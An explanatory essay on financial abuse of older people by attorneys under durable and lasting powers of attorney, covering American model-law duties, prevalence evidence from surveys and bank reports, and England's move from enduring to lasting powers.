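# Financial abuse under powers of attorney and the safeguards against it

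## Why the donor of a durable power often cannot check its use

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the donor, gives another, the attorney, authority to act in the donor's place. The attorney is usually a relative and need not be a lawyer. American statutes call the donor the "principal" and the attorney the "agent" or "attorney-in-fact". Some people sign one for convenience, such as before a long trip, but many sign because they expect that illness or dementia may one day leave them unable to manage their money.

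A power of attorney can authorize the sale of one named house or cover nearly everything the donor owns. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for American states, includes a form on which the donor initials subjects such as real property, banks, stocks and bonds, insurance, retirement plans and taxes. Each subject stands for a long statutory description of what the attorney may do, so a few initials can give one person authority over the donor's current account, investment portfolio and house. Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann report in *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a study for the American state courts, that a signature and a notary are generally enough to create a power. Forms are free online, and registration is required only for land transactions in some states.

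At common law, an attorney's authority used to end when the donor lost mental capacity, meaning the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. An attorney only exercises a power belonging to the donor, so a donor who could no longer decide to sell a house could not decide to sell it through someone else either. This meant that the authority ended just when an ageing donor needed someone to use it.

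Legislatures reversed the rule by allowing durable powers, which stay valid after the donor loses capacity. Virginia did so in 1954. The Uniform Probate Code, an American model statute mainly about inheritance, included durable powers in 1969, and a separate Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act followed in 1979. England and Wales introduced the enduring power with an Act of 1985 and replaced it with the lasting power under an Act of 2005.

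Under the earlier uniform act, a power was durable only if the document said so. Under the 2006 Act, a power is durable unless the document expressly provides that incapacity ends it. The commissioners assumed, probably rightly, that most donors want durability to avoid guardianship, but someone who fills in a form before a holiday now gets a durable power by default. The power also does not lapse with time unless the donor sets an end date, so if the donor signed it at sixty, the attorney can still use it when the donor is eighty-five.

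The 2006 Act takes effect only in states that enact it, and each state may change it. In 2013, Keilitz and her co-authors listed thirteen states and the US Virgin Islands as having enacted it. The National Notary Association now records about thirty states and the District of Columbia. The drafting body is now called the Uniform Law Commission, and its catalogue of model statutes, *Current Acts*, describes the 2006 Act as chiefly a set of default rules, with safeguards to deter and detect financial abuse.

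The Act had to balance those safeguards against the aim of getting powers of attorney accepted. Before drafting it, the commissioners drew on a survey with 371 replies, largely from lawyers in the field, across forty-four jurisdictions. More than 70 per cent of respondents wanted safeguards against abuse by attorneys, and more than 70 per cent wanted penalties for banks and others who refuse to honour a power. The Act provides both. People who deal with an attorney must normally accept a power that the donor has acknowledged before a notary, and in exchange they have no duty to investigate the attorney. A cashier or broker who sees the money move therefore has little legal reason to ask about it.

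### What the attorney owes the donor

An attorney is a fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws found that this status was well settled but that most state statutes did not make clear what it required, so the 2006 Act spells out the duties. Three of them bind every attorney, and the donor cannot waive them. The attorney must follow the donor's reasonable expectations, as far as the attorney actually knows them, and otherwise act in the donor's best interest. The attorney must also act in good faith, which the Act defines as honesty in fact, and stay within the authority given.

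Further duties apply unless the document changes them. The attorney must act loyally for the donor's benefit, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair impartial judgment, take ordinary care, and keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions. The attorney must also try to preserve the donor's inheritance plans, if the attorney knows them and they still suit the donor's interests.

The traditional rule required an attorney to act solely for the donor's benefit. The 2006 Act loosened this duty of loyalty, so an attorney who acts with care and in the donor's best interest is not liable merely because the attorney also benefits. The commissioners made this change because most attorneys are relatives who already own property jointly with the donor or expect to inherit from them. A daughter who spends her mother's money on the roof of a house they own together, for example, may be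 acting properly. A benefit to the attorney is therefore no longer enough to establish wrongdoing. Someone must also work out whether the transaction served the donor, which requires records and a person willing to read them.

An attorney should also keep the donor's property apart from everyone else's. The 2006 Act has no separate rule on this, but the general law of agency does, and that law still applies where the Act does not displace it. The rule serves largely to preserve evidence of whose money is whose. Once a son has run his mother's pension through his own account for three years, it is very hard to tell whose money paid for what.

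The Act is stricter about gifts. Authority to handle the donor's property in general does not include authority to give it away, which the donor must grant expressly. The donor must also expressly grant authority to change who inherits a pension or a life insurance policy, or to create rights of survivorship, under which a co-owner takes the whole when the other dies. American lawyers call these "hot powers", and the model form carries a warning above them. An attorney who is not the donor's ancestor, spouse or descendant cannot use them to benefit himself or his dependants unless the document allows it. A son with a power to make gifts can therefore make one to himself, subject to his other duties. Yet Vincenti and Ehmke (2021), in *Abuse of Power of Attorney*, a guide for families and professionals in Wyoming, name relatives holding powers, especially adult children, as the largest source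 of financial exploitation.

### Who can check the attorney

The attorney owes all of these duties to the donor, and a donor with capacity is well placed to enforce them. She can ask for the accounts, revoke the power or appoint someone else. If a worried relative asks a court to review the attorney's actions, she can also have the case dismissed, unless the court finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke the power. This seems fair to a donor who wants to keep her finances private from her children.

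A durable power stays in force after the donor loses capacity. The attorney keeps the same access to the accounts, but the donor, who has the clearest right to object, can no longer read the statements or use that right. The commissioners say they set minimum duties because the attorney will probably act at times when the donor cannot monitor the attorney's conduct, but setting duties does not provide anyone to enforce them.

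Some people other than the donor can require the attorney to account for the money. Under the 2006 Act an attorney must disclose receipts and payments if a court orders it, or if a guardian, another fiduciary acting for the donor, or a government agency with authority to protect the donor's welfare requests it. After the donor's death, the person who administers the estate can ask. The attorney then has thirty days to comply, or to explain a delay of up to thirty more. Relatives and friends have no such right of their own, because the commissioners wanted to protect the donor's financial privacy. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 64.2-1612* (2026), a bill about the attorney's duty of disclosure, shows that legislators are still working on this rule.

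The donor's spouse, parents, descendants, likely heirs and caregiver may petition a court to review the attorney's conduct, as may anyone else who shows sufficient interest in the donor's welfare. The commissioners thought that in many circumstances this might be the only way to detect and stop abuse of a donor who lacks capacity. But it is a weak way to detect abuse, because a relative needs some ground for suspicion before paying a lawyer and cannot demand the bank records that would provide it.

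So discovery depends largely on luck. Keilitz and colleagues observe that there is no routine oversight unless the document requires accounts, and that the donor's entire assets can disappear unless the donor or an observant relative, friend or caregiver acts on a suspicion.

Even a relative with formal authority may see very little. In one family that University of Wyoming researchers interviewed, the parents had appointed two siblings as attorneys together. Vincenti and Ehmke report one sibling's account, using false names. According to that sibling, the other, Hilary, had their mother sign papers for a savings account while the mother was in hospital, and then denied that the account existed. The sibling learned only after months of pressing that Hilary and her husband were joint owners of it with rights of survivorship. The couple had also got the mother to sign a new power that made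 the husband another attorney, and he sold the father's truck, tractor and camper, almost entirely for cash and without receipts. This is one side of a family quarrel. But if the couple held the savings account as owners and not as attorneys, even complete records of everything done under the power would have left it out.

Donors usually lose capacity gradually. Hafemeister (2003), in *Financial Abuse of the Elderly in Domestic Settings*, a review for the American National Research Council, says that abuse within families typically continues over a long period. It can begin as honest help and turn into taking money or property as the older person's abilities decline. During those years the donor may still have every legal right to supervise the attorney but be steadily less able to do so. She may also depend on the attorney for shopping, company and lifts to the doctor, which makes it awkward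 to ask for receipts.

### Why people accept the risk

If someone without a durable power loses the capacity to manage their property, somebody has to go to court. In the United States, a judge appoints a guardian or conservator to manage the property (the titles vary by state). In England and Wales, the Court of Protection appoints a deputy, who works under continuing supervision. The donor of a durable power gives up this supervision, and most donors have good reasons to do so.

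A durable power can avoid much of the expense, delay and indignity of a court application. It may cost no more than a form and a notary's fee, whereas an application involves court fees, evidence about the person's capacity and usually lawyers, and costs much more if relatives fight over it. An attorney under a power already in force can pay the care home this week, but an applicant has no authority over the accounts until the court grants it. The court must also look into the person's finances and find that they cannot manage, while a power keeps these matters within the family.

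A donor chooses the attorney, while a judge chooses the guardian. In America, however, the donor can influence the judge's choice. The 2006 Act lets a donor nominate a future guardian in the power itself, and an optional clause requires the court to follow the nomination unless there is good cause not to. If the court appoints someone, the attorney becomes accountable to that person as well as to the donor. Under another optional clause, the attorney's authority then continues until the court limits or ends it.

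The sixteen specialists whom Keilitz and colleagues interviewed regarded guardianship as more expensive, intrusive and cumbersome than a power of attorney. Several had helped to draft the 2006 Act or led associations of lawyers in this field, so they were probably inclined to favor powers of attorney, but few people seem to dispute that guardianship costs more. Court appointment does not rule out theft either. Hafemeister lists misuse of a conservatorship among the forms of financial abuse.

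The same specialists insisted that any reform should keep powers cheap, easy to obtain and out of court. This seriously constrains every safeguard. Compulsory accounts, registration and outside approval would each make abuse harder to hide, but each would also reduce the advantages that lead people to sign a power.

### How the abuse happens

Abuse is often hard to tell from generosity or bad judgment. Donors do want to help their children or reward whoever looks after them, and Hafemeister notes that both sides may feel the relative has some claim to the money. Even experienced professionals struggle to separate an unwise but genuine gift from one that a relative extracted by pressure. American states also differ on whether careless handling counts, or only deliberate misuse. With those difficulties in mind, these are the main ways in which things go wrong:

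- A relative or carer gets the donor to sign the power by deception, threats or steady pressure, or puts it in front of a donor who no longer understands it.
- Somebody forges the donor's signature, so that there was never a real grant of authority at all.
- An attorney with a valid power uses it for personal gain, for example by paying his own bills from the donor's account or buying the donor's house for less than it is worth.
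- An attorney makes gifts, to himself or to others, that the document does not authorise or that leave the donor short.
- An attorney neglects the job: bills go unpaid, money for care sits unspent, or investments lose value because nobody is looking after them.
- An attorney goes on using the power after the donor has revoked it. Under the 2006 Act a bank that deals in good faith and does not know of the revocation can still rely on the document, and the transaction binds the donor.

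## How common abuse by attorneys is

Nobody knows what share of attorneys abuse their powers. Calculating a rate would require counts of the powers in use and of those abused, and both counts are mostly missing.

Most powers of attorney in the United States are never registered, so there is no national total from which to calculate a rate of abuse. England and Wales have a total because a lasting power of attorney has no effect until a public office registers it, but nobody records which ones attorneys are using.

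Abuse by attorneys is hard to count because researchers usually survey older people about financial abuse in general. The published results rarely separate a son who drains his mother's savings under a power of attorney from a grandson who steals his grandmother's bank card. The surveys also leave out anyone who cannot manage an interview, including donors with advanced dementia, who are the least able to notice what an attorney is doing.

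The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (2021) cites an international review by Ho and colleagues that gives good reason to think surveys miss a lot of abuse. About 10 per cent of older people reported abuse of some kind when researchers questioned them directly, but the figure was 34 per cent when researchers questioned carers, care workers, doctors and nurses about the older people they dealt with. The second set of studies included people with cognitive decline and people in care homes. The informants were also not describing a random sample, and they were reporting every kind of abuse, so 34 per cent is not a corrected figure.

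### What older people report

The institute's own survey is one of the largest of its kind. Between February and May 2020, interviewers rang random telephone numbers and spoke to 7,000 people aged 65 or over who lived in private homes. They left out nursing-home residents, people without a telephone and people too ill or impaired to take part. The response rate was 15.5 per cent. An abusive relative might also answer the phone or listen in, so the interviewers introduced the survey as one about wellbeing. The institute thinks its figures are probably too low.

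Two per cent of respondents, roughly 140 people, reported financial abuse in the previous twelve months, according to *Elder abuse in Australia*, a 2022 series of short summaries from the Australian Institute of Family Studies. The definition covered abuse by relatives, friends, carers and other people the victim knew, but not by strangers.

The published list of acts does not include misuse of a power of attorney. The closest is making financial decisions for someone without permission, which 7 per cent of the victims reported, or about ten people in the whole sample of 7,000. An attorney who emptied an account might equally be counted under taking money or property without permission, which 34 per cent of victims reported. The most common complaint, at 42 per cent, was pressure to give or lend something, which does not require a power of attorney.

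*Under the Radar* (2011) was an attempt to measure how much abuse of older people in New York stays hidden. Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging interviewed a representative sample of older people across the state and estimated how many cases had come to the attention of the agencies that serve victims. *The New York State Cost of Financial Exploitation Study* (2016) gives the results for financial exploitation. Among 4,156 people aged 60 or over, 42 in every 1,000 reported exploitation within a year. That was 43.9 times the rate in the agencies' records for 2008, so only about one case in 44 had reached an agency.

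This ratio is uncertain because *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, a separate analysis of 4,156 New Yorkers, evidently the same ones, produced a lower figure. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that 2.7 per cent of them had experienced exploitation in the previous year and 4.7 per cent over a longer period. If the agencies' count stayed the same, 2.7 per cent would mean that about one case in 28 came to light.

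The survey included only "cognitively intact" people, while the agencies presumably dealt with some victims who were not. The gap could easily be wider for people with dementia. The ratio also covers exploitation by anyone, whether or not they held a power of attorney.

### What banks report

Banks see the money move, so their records avoid some of the problems with surveys. American banks must report suspicious transactions above $5,000 to the Treasury, and money transmitters and similar businesses must report those above $2,000. Since 2013 the reporting form has had a box for "elder financial exploitation". The first public analysis of these reports was *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. CFPB staff read a random sample of 1,051 reports from April 2013 to September 2017.

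In about 7 per cent of the reports, the suspect was a fiduciary. This category includes guardians, trustees and people who manage someone's government benefits as well as attorneys, so the share for attorneys alone may be lower. The sample represented about 164,000 reports over four and a half years, of which about 11,500 would have involved fiduciaries.

The 7 per cent figure also combines reports from two different kinds of business. Money transmitters and similar firms filed 44 per cent of the reports in the sample. Their reports were mostly about scams by strangers, and only 2 per cent of the suspects were people the victim knew. Without those reports, the fiduciary share rises to roughly 12 per cent, so a bank manager is considerably more likely to encounter this kind of abuse than the 7 per cent figure implies.

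Losses were larger when the suspect was a fiduciary:

| Suspect | Reports with a loss to the older person | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 75% | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Family member | 82% | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Caregiver outside the family | 76% | $57,800 | $21,800 |
| Fiduciary | 88% | $83,600 | $33,800 |

The rows for relatives and caregivers include those who were also fiduciaries. The CFPB calculated the loss figures only from reports in which the whole suspicious amount was a loss to the older person, so the fiduciary average probably comes from a few dozen cases, and one or two very large thefts could raise it considerably. The median is less sensitive to such thefts, and it is still about four times the median for strangers. But people with more money may be more likely to have appointed someone to manage it, and the thresholds keep many small thefts out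 of the data.

These reports record suspicions that may not have been investigated. The CFPB estimated that the 63,500 reports filed in 2017 represented fewer than 2 per cent of that year's incidents. Its *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021) puts the 2020 total slightly lower, at 62,014. Estimates of what older Americans lose each year range from $2.9 billion to $36.5 billion, which is too wide a range to be much use.

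### Concerns raised in England and Wales

The figures closest to a rate of abuse come from England and Wales, where the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) registers powers of attorney, supervises deputies and looks into concerns about both. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives 10,620,245 powers on the register at the end of March 2026. During the year, people raised 13,183 concerns, and the OPG accepted 3,645 of them for investigation. That is about 12 concerns and 3.4 accepted cases per 10,000 registered powers.

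It would be comforting to read this as an abuse rate of about a tenth of one per cent, but neither number measures abuse.

The published total of concerns includes some about deputies, who held 64,456 appointments at the end of the year, and does not count them separately from those about attorneys. Other concerns are about a donor's care rather than money. A concern may also turn out to be a misunderstanding, and only 13 per cent of the year's investigations led to action in the Court of Protection.

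The number of accepted cases depends partly on how the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) chooses to work. Concerns rose by 17 per cent over the year, which might suggest more abuse, but accepted cases fell from 3,823 to 3,645. The OPG attributes the fall to stricter sorting of concerns and more attention to large, complex cases. It also no longer opens a full investigation whenever care home fees go unpaid. Instead, it first asks the attorneys to deal with the bill.

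The number of registered powers is an equally awkward denominator. Donors can make one lasting power for property and money and another for health and care, and many make both, so the 10.6 million powers belong to a smaller number of people. Many attorneys have also never used their powers, because the donor is still managing well. The OPG received 1,589,500 applications in 2025 to 2026, equal to about 15 per cent of the register. Each new power that goes unused lowers the apparent rate of abuse, even if attorneys' behaviour doesn't change. Nobody publishes the share of powers in use. If it were one in ten, the same concerns would come to about 124 per 10,000 powers in use, or 1.2 per cent.

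Some abuse also never reaches the OPG. The office's oversight ends when the donor dies, which is often when relatives first go through the bank statements, so a theft they discover while settling the estate may never enter these figures.

### The estimate of 10 to 15 per cent

Denzil Lush, then head of the Court of Protection, reportedly gave a much higher estimate: that attorneys abused 10 to 15 per cent of enduring powers, the type that lasting powers replaced in 2007. This estimate is hard to trace to a published count, and there may never have been one.

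If the judge's estimate covered all enduring powers, nobody could have measured the rate of abuse. An attorney had to register an enduring power only when the donor was losing capacity, so families could use one for years without telling any public office. If he meant only registered powers, the court at least knew how many there were, but he would still have been generalising from the cases that reached him. Judges mostly see families in which something has gone wrong, which would make the estimate too high, while thefts that nobody noticed would make it too low. There is no way to tell which error was larger.

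Whether the figure is believable also depends heavily on what counts as abuse. A rate of 10 to 15 per cent seems quite believable if abuse includes a daughter keeping no receipts and giving the grandchildren more at Christmas than the law allows. If it means only theft, the figure is alarming and needs much better evidence.

Current figures cannot confirm or rule out the estimate. If concerns in England come to light as rarely as exploitation did in New York, at one case in 44, the 13,183 concerns would represent about 580,000 cases in a year, or 5.5 per cent of registered powers. The same calculation with accepted cases gives 1.5 per cent. Attorneys often act for several years, so either figure could eventually add up to about 10 per cent. But the New York ratio covers theft by anyone, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for English attorneys, so the estimate is best treated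 as an experienced judge's impression.

### Who the abusers and victims are

The evidence on who commits the abuse is somewhat better. In the Australian survey, sons and daughters made up a third of the people who committed financial abuse, compared with 9 per cent for friends, 7 per cent for siblings and 5 per cent for spouses. Victims named a son as the main abuser about twice as often as a daughter. More than half of the main abusers had financial problems, and 37 per cent had mental health problems.

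Adult children also hold most of the powers. In the summary on wills and powers of attorney from the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Elder abuse in Australia* series, 52 per cent of respondents had granted an enduring power, the Australian equivalent of a durable one. Among those with an active power, 70 per cent had appointed a son or daughter and 20 per cent a spouse or partner. That parents appoint their children so often may partly explain why Vincenti and Ehmke name adult children as the largest group of exploiters. Their ranking therefore does not show that a son is a riskier choice than a nephew or a friend.

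Men and women in the Australian survey reported financial abuse at similar rates. People who were separated, divorced or poorer were more likely to report it. In the American bank reports, at least a third of those who lost money were 80 or over. The true share is probably above 40 per cent, because many reports left out the person's age.

Abuse of people with dementia may differ from the abuse that surveys describe. The Australian Institute of Family Studies discusses a study of calls to a Queensland helpline that compared victims with and without cognitive impairment. Those with an impairment were older and more likely to depend on the abuser. Their abusers were more likely to show "inheritance impatience", meaning that they wanted the money before the older person died. Mental illness and substance abuse were more common among the abusers of people without an impairment. Helpline callers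 are not a representative group, but the study suggests that surveys may mostly capture abusers like the troubled son who presses his mother for a loan, while the abusive attorney of a donor without capacity could be a fairly well-organised person who already regards the house as his.

A donor with advanced dementia also cannot raise the abuse with the person responsible or seek help. Most people who reported financial abuse in the Australian survey had done something to stop it, and 59 per cent had spoken to the person responsible. Only three in ten had sought help or advice.

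Interviews with 31 relatives from 24 American families help to explain why relatives often do not notice the abuse in time. Crittenden, Bobitt and colleagues analysed them in *Power of Attorney Factors and Conditions Influencing Elder Family Financial Exploitation*. All the families had experienced exploitation by a relative, so the interviews cannot show how common it is. The researchers looked for features of the power of attorney, and of the professionals involved with it, that had made the exploitation worse.

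Three problems came up repeatedly. Lawyers had conflicts of interest involving the attorney, relatives thought the lawyers they consulted did not know enough, and the arrangements were secret. Secrecy is the most useful of these problems for judging safeguards, because relatives who do not know that a power exists have no reason to ask how the attorney is using it. These are relatives' accounts, though, and some of those relatives may have had an inheritance at stake.

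### Whether powers cause the abuse

People disagree about whether a power of attorney causes abuse or only makes it easier for an existing abuser. Crittenden and colleagues consider a properly made power an important protection against exploitation by relatives. For instance, a donor who appoints an honest daughter may keep a dishonest son away from the accounts.

In the Australian survey, 13 per cent of people with an active enduring power reported elder abuse of some kind in the previous year. The figure was 17 per cent among those who had never granted one and 15 per cent among those whose power was no longer active.

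This is weak evidence that powers of attorney protect anyone. The figures cover physical, sexual and psychological abuse and neglect as well as financial abuse. Poorer respondents were less likely to have a power of attorney and more likely to report financial abuse, so wealth may explain some of the difference. People also tend to appoint a relative they trust, and those without one may already be at greater risk. Most importantly, the survey left out donors who lacked the capacity to take part, so most of the people it compared could still check their own bank statements.

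There is also evidence that a power of attorney can help to cause abuse. *Powers of attorney and financial abuse of older people in Australia* (Australian Institute of Family Studies, 2020) notes that attorneys who do not understand their duties can end up misusing a power. For example, a son might think the document makes his mother's money partly his, and spend savings he might never have touched without it.

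Describing the power as a tool seems more accurate for deliberate thieves. Someone willing to steal from a parent can also use a bank card, a joint account or pressure. A power of attorney lets them reach the parent's investments and house as well, and provides an innocent explanation if a bank clerk asks. The larger losses in the American reports are consistent with this but do not prove it. Nobody can yet say how much of the abuse would have happened without the power. A fair test would follow people who have lost capacity and compare those whose attorneys act unsupervised with similar people whose money is managed by a court-appointed deputy.

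## England's move from enduring to lasting powers

England and Wales have had two kinds of durable power of attorney, which differ mainly in when they must be registered with a public office. An attorney had to register an enduring power of attorney (EPA) only when the donor began to lose capacity, whereas nobody can use a lasting power of attorney (LPA) until the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) has registered it. The newer rule closed an obvious gap, but it also means that the official check takes place before most attorneys have handled the donor's money.

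### How an enduring power worked

Under the *Enduring Powers of Attorney Act 1985*, the donor and the attorney each had to sign a standard form before a witness. The donor confirmed that he had read the printed explanation, or that someone had read it to him, and that he wanted the power to survive a loss of capacity. The attorney confirmed that he understood his duty to register. No independent person had to check that the donor understood the form or was signing it willingly.

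Unless the donor had added a condition, the attorney could start using the power immediately. Once he had reason to believe that the donor was losing or had lost capacity, he had to notify the donor and certain relatives and apply to the Court of Protection to register the power. If the donor had lost capacity, the attorney could do little before registration except maintain the donor and prevent loss to the estate, and he could do those things only after applying.

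Relatives had five weeks to object. They could argue that the power was invalid or had ended, that the donor was not yet losing capacity, that someone had used fraud or undue pressure, or that the attorney was unsuitable. If no one made a valid objection, the court normally had to register the power.

The weakness was that the attorney decided when to notify the court and the donor's relatives. A son who was stealing from his mother had to tell them that she was losing the capacity to supervise him. If he didn't, he lost his legal authority when she lost capacity, but the document looked the same, and the law protected a bank that dealt with him without knowing of her condition. Staying silent was also less risky for him than lying, because the Act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly making a false statement in an application but did not make it an offence to fail to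 apply.

### What the critics found

The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, had proposed this scheme in 1983. In *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1993), the Commission reported that many of the people it consulted thought registration did no good, because it burdened conscientious attorneys who would have behaved well without it, and dishonest ones could ignore it.

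Registration was a weak check even when it happened. The court did not usually ask for independent medical evidence that the donor had lost capacity, and it could excuse an attorney from notifying the donor.

The Commission also worried about how easily people could sign EPAs. By the court's count, 98.4 per cent of the EPAs sent for registration gave the attorney authority over everything the donor owned. A donor needed only to understand that the attorney would have complete authority and could do anything the donor could have done, that this would continue after the donor lost capacity, and that the donor could not then revoke the power without the court. After a 1988 court decision, a donor could validly sign a power on the same day that the attorney began to register it on the grounds that the donor was losing capacity.

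In 1991 Stephen Cretney and three colleagues studied enduring powers of attorney (EPAs) for the Lord Chancellor. They saw "no clear indication of what registration is designed to achieve" and thought a doctor's certificate at signing would protect donors better. Lawyers drafted most EPAs but did not always see the donor first, and it was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for the donor or the attorney.

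The Commission provisionally proposed abolishing registration and putting the safeguards at signing. A lawyer and a doctor would both certify that the donor had capacity. The donor would also name at least two people, and the attorney could not act until those people had acknowledged the power. The Commission did not want to make every attorney file accounts, because it thought this would often be unnecessary and burdensome.

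By 1995 the Commission had changed its mind about registration. Its final report proposed that every new power be registered before anyone used it, according to the Ministry of Justice's consultation paper *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney* (2021). The ministry also reports that some estimates in the mid-1990s put the rate of abuse as high as 20 per cent. It does not say who made them, so they are no easier to check than the judge Denzil Lush's estimate of 10 to 15 per cent.

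The government also did not require attorneys to submit accounts routinely. In a written answer in Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament, the minister Geoff Hoon said that attorneys had a duty to keep accounts but that nobody routinely checked them. The court could ask to see accounts if it had a reason. He said that requiring them from all attorneys would burden the attorneys and cost donors' estates money.

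### How a lasting power comes into use

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 created the LPA, which can cover health and care as well as property. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* confirm that existing EPAs kept their legal effect. Donors could sign new EPAs until 30 September 2007, and an attorney can still use an EPA without registering it while the donor has capacity, as the Legal Action Group explains. The old gap therefore remains for EPAs. In 2021 the OPG was still receiving 40 to 50 EPAs a day, or roughly 10,000 a year.

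An LPA for property goes through these steps:

1. The donor fills in an official form, on paper or with an online tool that produces pages to print. She names the attorneys, decides whether they must act together or may act separately, and can add instructions.
2. The donor signs before a witness. A certificate provider then certifies that she understands the power and that nobody is pressing her to make it. After that, each attorney signs before a witness. The witnesses only have to see the signatures and need not check who is signing.
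3. The donor or an attorney applies to the OPG and pays a fee. There is no deadline for this. In 2019/20, about 4 per cent of applications arrived more than 200 days after the donor had signed.
4. The OPG checks the form, and a four-week waiting period gives people time to object. The donor may have named people whom the applicant must tell about the application. An objector can tell the OPG that an attorney has died or gone bankrupt, for example, but allegations of fraud or pressure go to the Court of Protection.
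5. If nothing stands in the way, the OPG registers the power and sends it back. In 2025/26, registration took 45 working days on average, according to the Office of the Public Guardian.
6. The attorney shows the power to a bank, or gives the bank a code to view it online. If the donor has allowed it, the attorney can act on her instructions while she still has capacity. Otherwise the attorney must wait until she loses it.

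Nobody has to tell the Office of the Public Guardian when the donor of a lasting power loses capacity. This is a disadvantage compared with the enduring power, at least where the attorney was honest enough to register. When an attorney registered an enduring power, the donor's relatives learned that she was losing capacity and could object to an attorney whose conduct they had already seen. Most donors of lasting powers register early. In a ministry survey of more than 400 lawyers, 98 per cent said they always advised registering as soon as possible. The chance to object therefore often comes years before the attorney has done anything under the power.

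Early registration also lets a donor read the OPG's letter while she still has capacity and object to a power that she never signed. She can correct mistakes in the form too. If the OPG finds a serious mistake after she has lost capacity, she cannot make a new power, and somebody must ask the court to appoint a deputy.

### What the attorney must do with the money

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires an attorney to act in the donor's best interests, which are not only financial. The attorney must consider the donor's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and help her take part in the decision as far as she can. The attorney must also consult others, such as her carers, where practicable and appropriate. An attorney who has done all this complies with the duty if he reasonably believes that the decision is in her best interests.

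The attorney's belief has to be reasonable, so saying that he meant well is not enough. In Caldwell's *Financial abuse on the rise as power of attorney legal actions reach record high* (2019), the lawyer Peter King gives the example of attorneys who pay their own children's university fees from the donor's money and claim that it is "what they would have wanted". A court could well reject that claim, but only if someone notices the payments and brings them to its attention.

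The limit on gifts is more definite. An attorney may give presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays, weddings and Christmas, to people related to or connected with the donor, including the attorney. He may also give to charities that the donor supported or might have supported. Each gift must be reasonable in the circumstances, especially given the size of the donor's estate. The donor can narrow this permission in the document but cannot widen it, so an attorney who wants to give away more, perhaps to reduce inheritance tax, needs the court's approval.

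The American model act takes almost the opposite approach, requiring the donor's express permission for gifts but allowing that permission to cover large ones. The English rule does not physically stop a payment, but it gives an investigator a clearer limit to apply to bank statements, where a £40,000 birthday present to the attorney would be hard to justify.

### What registration tests

The OPG's role in registering LPAs is administrative. It checks that the document meets the Act's formal requirements and relies largely on other people to tell it that something is wrong. In 2021 the Ministry of Justice said the OPG's power to verify the information on the form was unclear.

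The OPG had never checked identity as part of the process, although some people who had made an LPA said they remembered showing identification. A lawyer who acts for the donor must check the donor's identity, but many people make an LPA without a lawyer. The ministry acknowledges that a relative who forges the donor's signature can also invent a witness. The relative would also need a false or dishonest certificate, and would have to keep the donor from seeing the OPG's letters. This is harder than forging one signature on an EPA, but quite possible for someone who lives with the donor and opens the post.

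Rejection figures can overstate how well registration filters applications. Professional Paraplanner's *Tens of thousands of lasting power of attorneys rejected every year* (2026) reports that the OPG rejected 48,945 applications in 2024/25 and, provisionally, 39,781 in 2025/26, about 2.5 per cent of that year's applications. The investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, which publicised the figures, blamed mistakes such as signing in the wrong order and sending pages out of order.

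There seems to be no published breakdown of these rejections into defects of form and suspected abuse, but older figures make it very likely that nearly all were for defects. In 2019/20, 7.24 per cent of LPAs had errors that the parties could correct, and another 8.24 per cent were invalid, so the donor had to start again. An earlier OPG analysis attributed 74 per cent of the correctable cases and 59 per cent of the invalid ones to signing and witnessing errors. It also found errors in 19 per cent of the forms sent in by members of the public, but in only 6 per cent of those from lawyers. One would expect these results from a test of form-filling, which can let a careful thief through and leave an honest family having to apply for a deputy.

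Registration does help in other ways. An attorney can no longer use an LPA without any public office knowing that it exists. Anyone can also ask the OPG to search the register. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Transforming the Services of the Office of the Public Guardian* (2013), a basic search at the time gave the attorneys' names, the date of registration and whether the donor had imposed restrictions. A search like this would partly address the secrecy that relatives complained of in Crittenden and colleagues' American interviews. But a relative has to think of asking, and the search does not show what the attorney has spent.

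### How the safeguards shrank

The safeguards at signing were already weaker in 2007 than those the Law Commission had proposed in 1993. The Commission had wanted certificates from both a lawyer and a doctor, but the new system accepted a certificate from a friend who had known the donor for two years. Peter King therefore says that the government "watered down" the safeguards from the start.

The government then simplified the process further:

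- By April 2013 it had cut the waiting period from six weeks to four, as part of a plan to make the OPG more efficient and move its services online.
- On 1 July 2013 the OPG launched its online tool for filling in the form. The donor still had to print and sign the result.
- In October 2013 the ministry consulted on shorter, plainer forms and on dropping the second certificate provider, whom a donor needed if she had nobody to notify. New forms followed in 2015, and a donor now needs only one certificate provider.

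The Ministry of Justice dropped the second certificate for practical reasons. People with few friends struggled to find two suitable certificate providers, and some donors avoided the requirement by naming someone they barely knew as the person to notify, who was unlikely to notice anything wrong. But lonely donors probably need protection more than most, and the change left them with one outside check instead of two.

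Nobody appears to have measured how much abuse the second certificate or the extra fortnight had prevented, so there is no good evidence on whether removing them did harm. LPA applications rose from about 390,000 in 2014/15 to almost 920,000 in 2019/20, although a lower fee and publicity may have contributed more to this than the shorter forms.

### Denzil Lush's warning

Lush retired from the Court of Protection in 2016. On 15 August 2017 the BBC reported criticisms of powers of attorney that he had made in the foreword to a new edition of a book, according to *Lasting powers of attorney in the news* (Butler Cole, 2017), a reply written for the legal education charity the Transparency Project. Lush had dealt with about 6,000 disputes over powers of attorney in twenty years as a judge, and said he would never sign one himself. He complained of a "lack of transparency" and accused the ministry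 and the OPG of being "disingenuous" in promoting the documents (Today's Wills and Probate, 2017).

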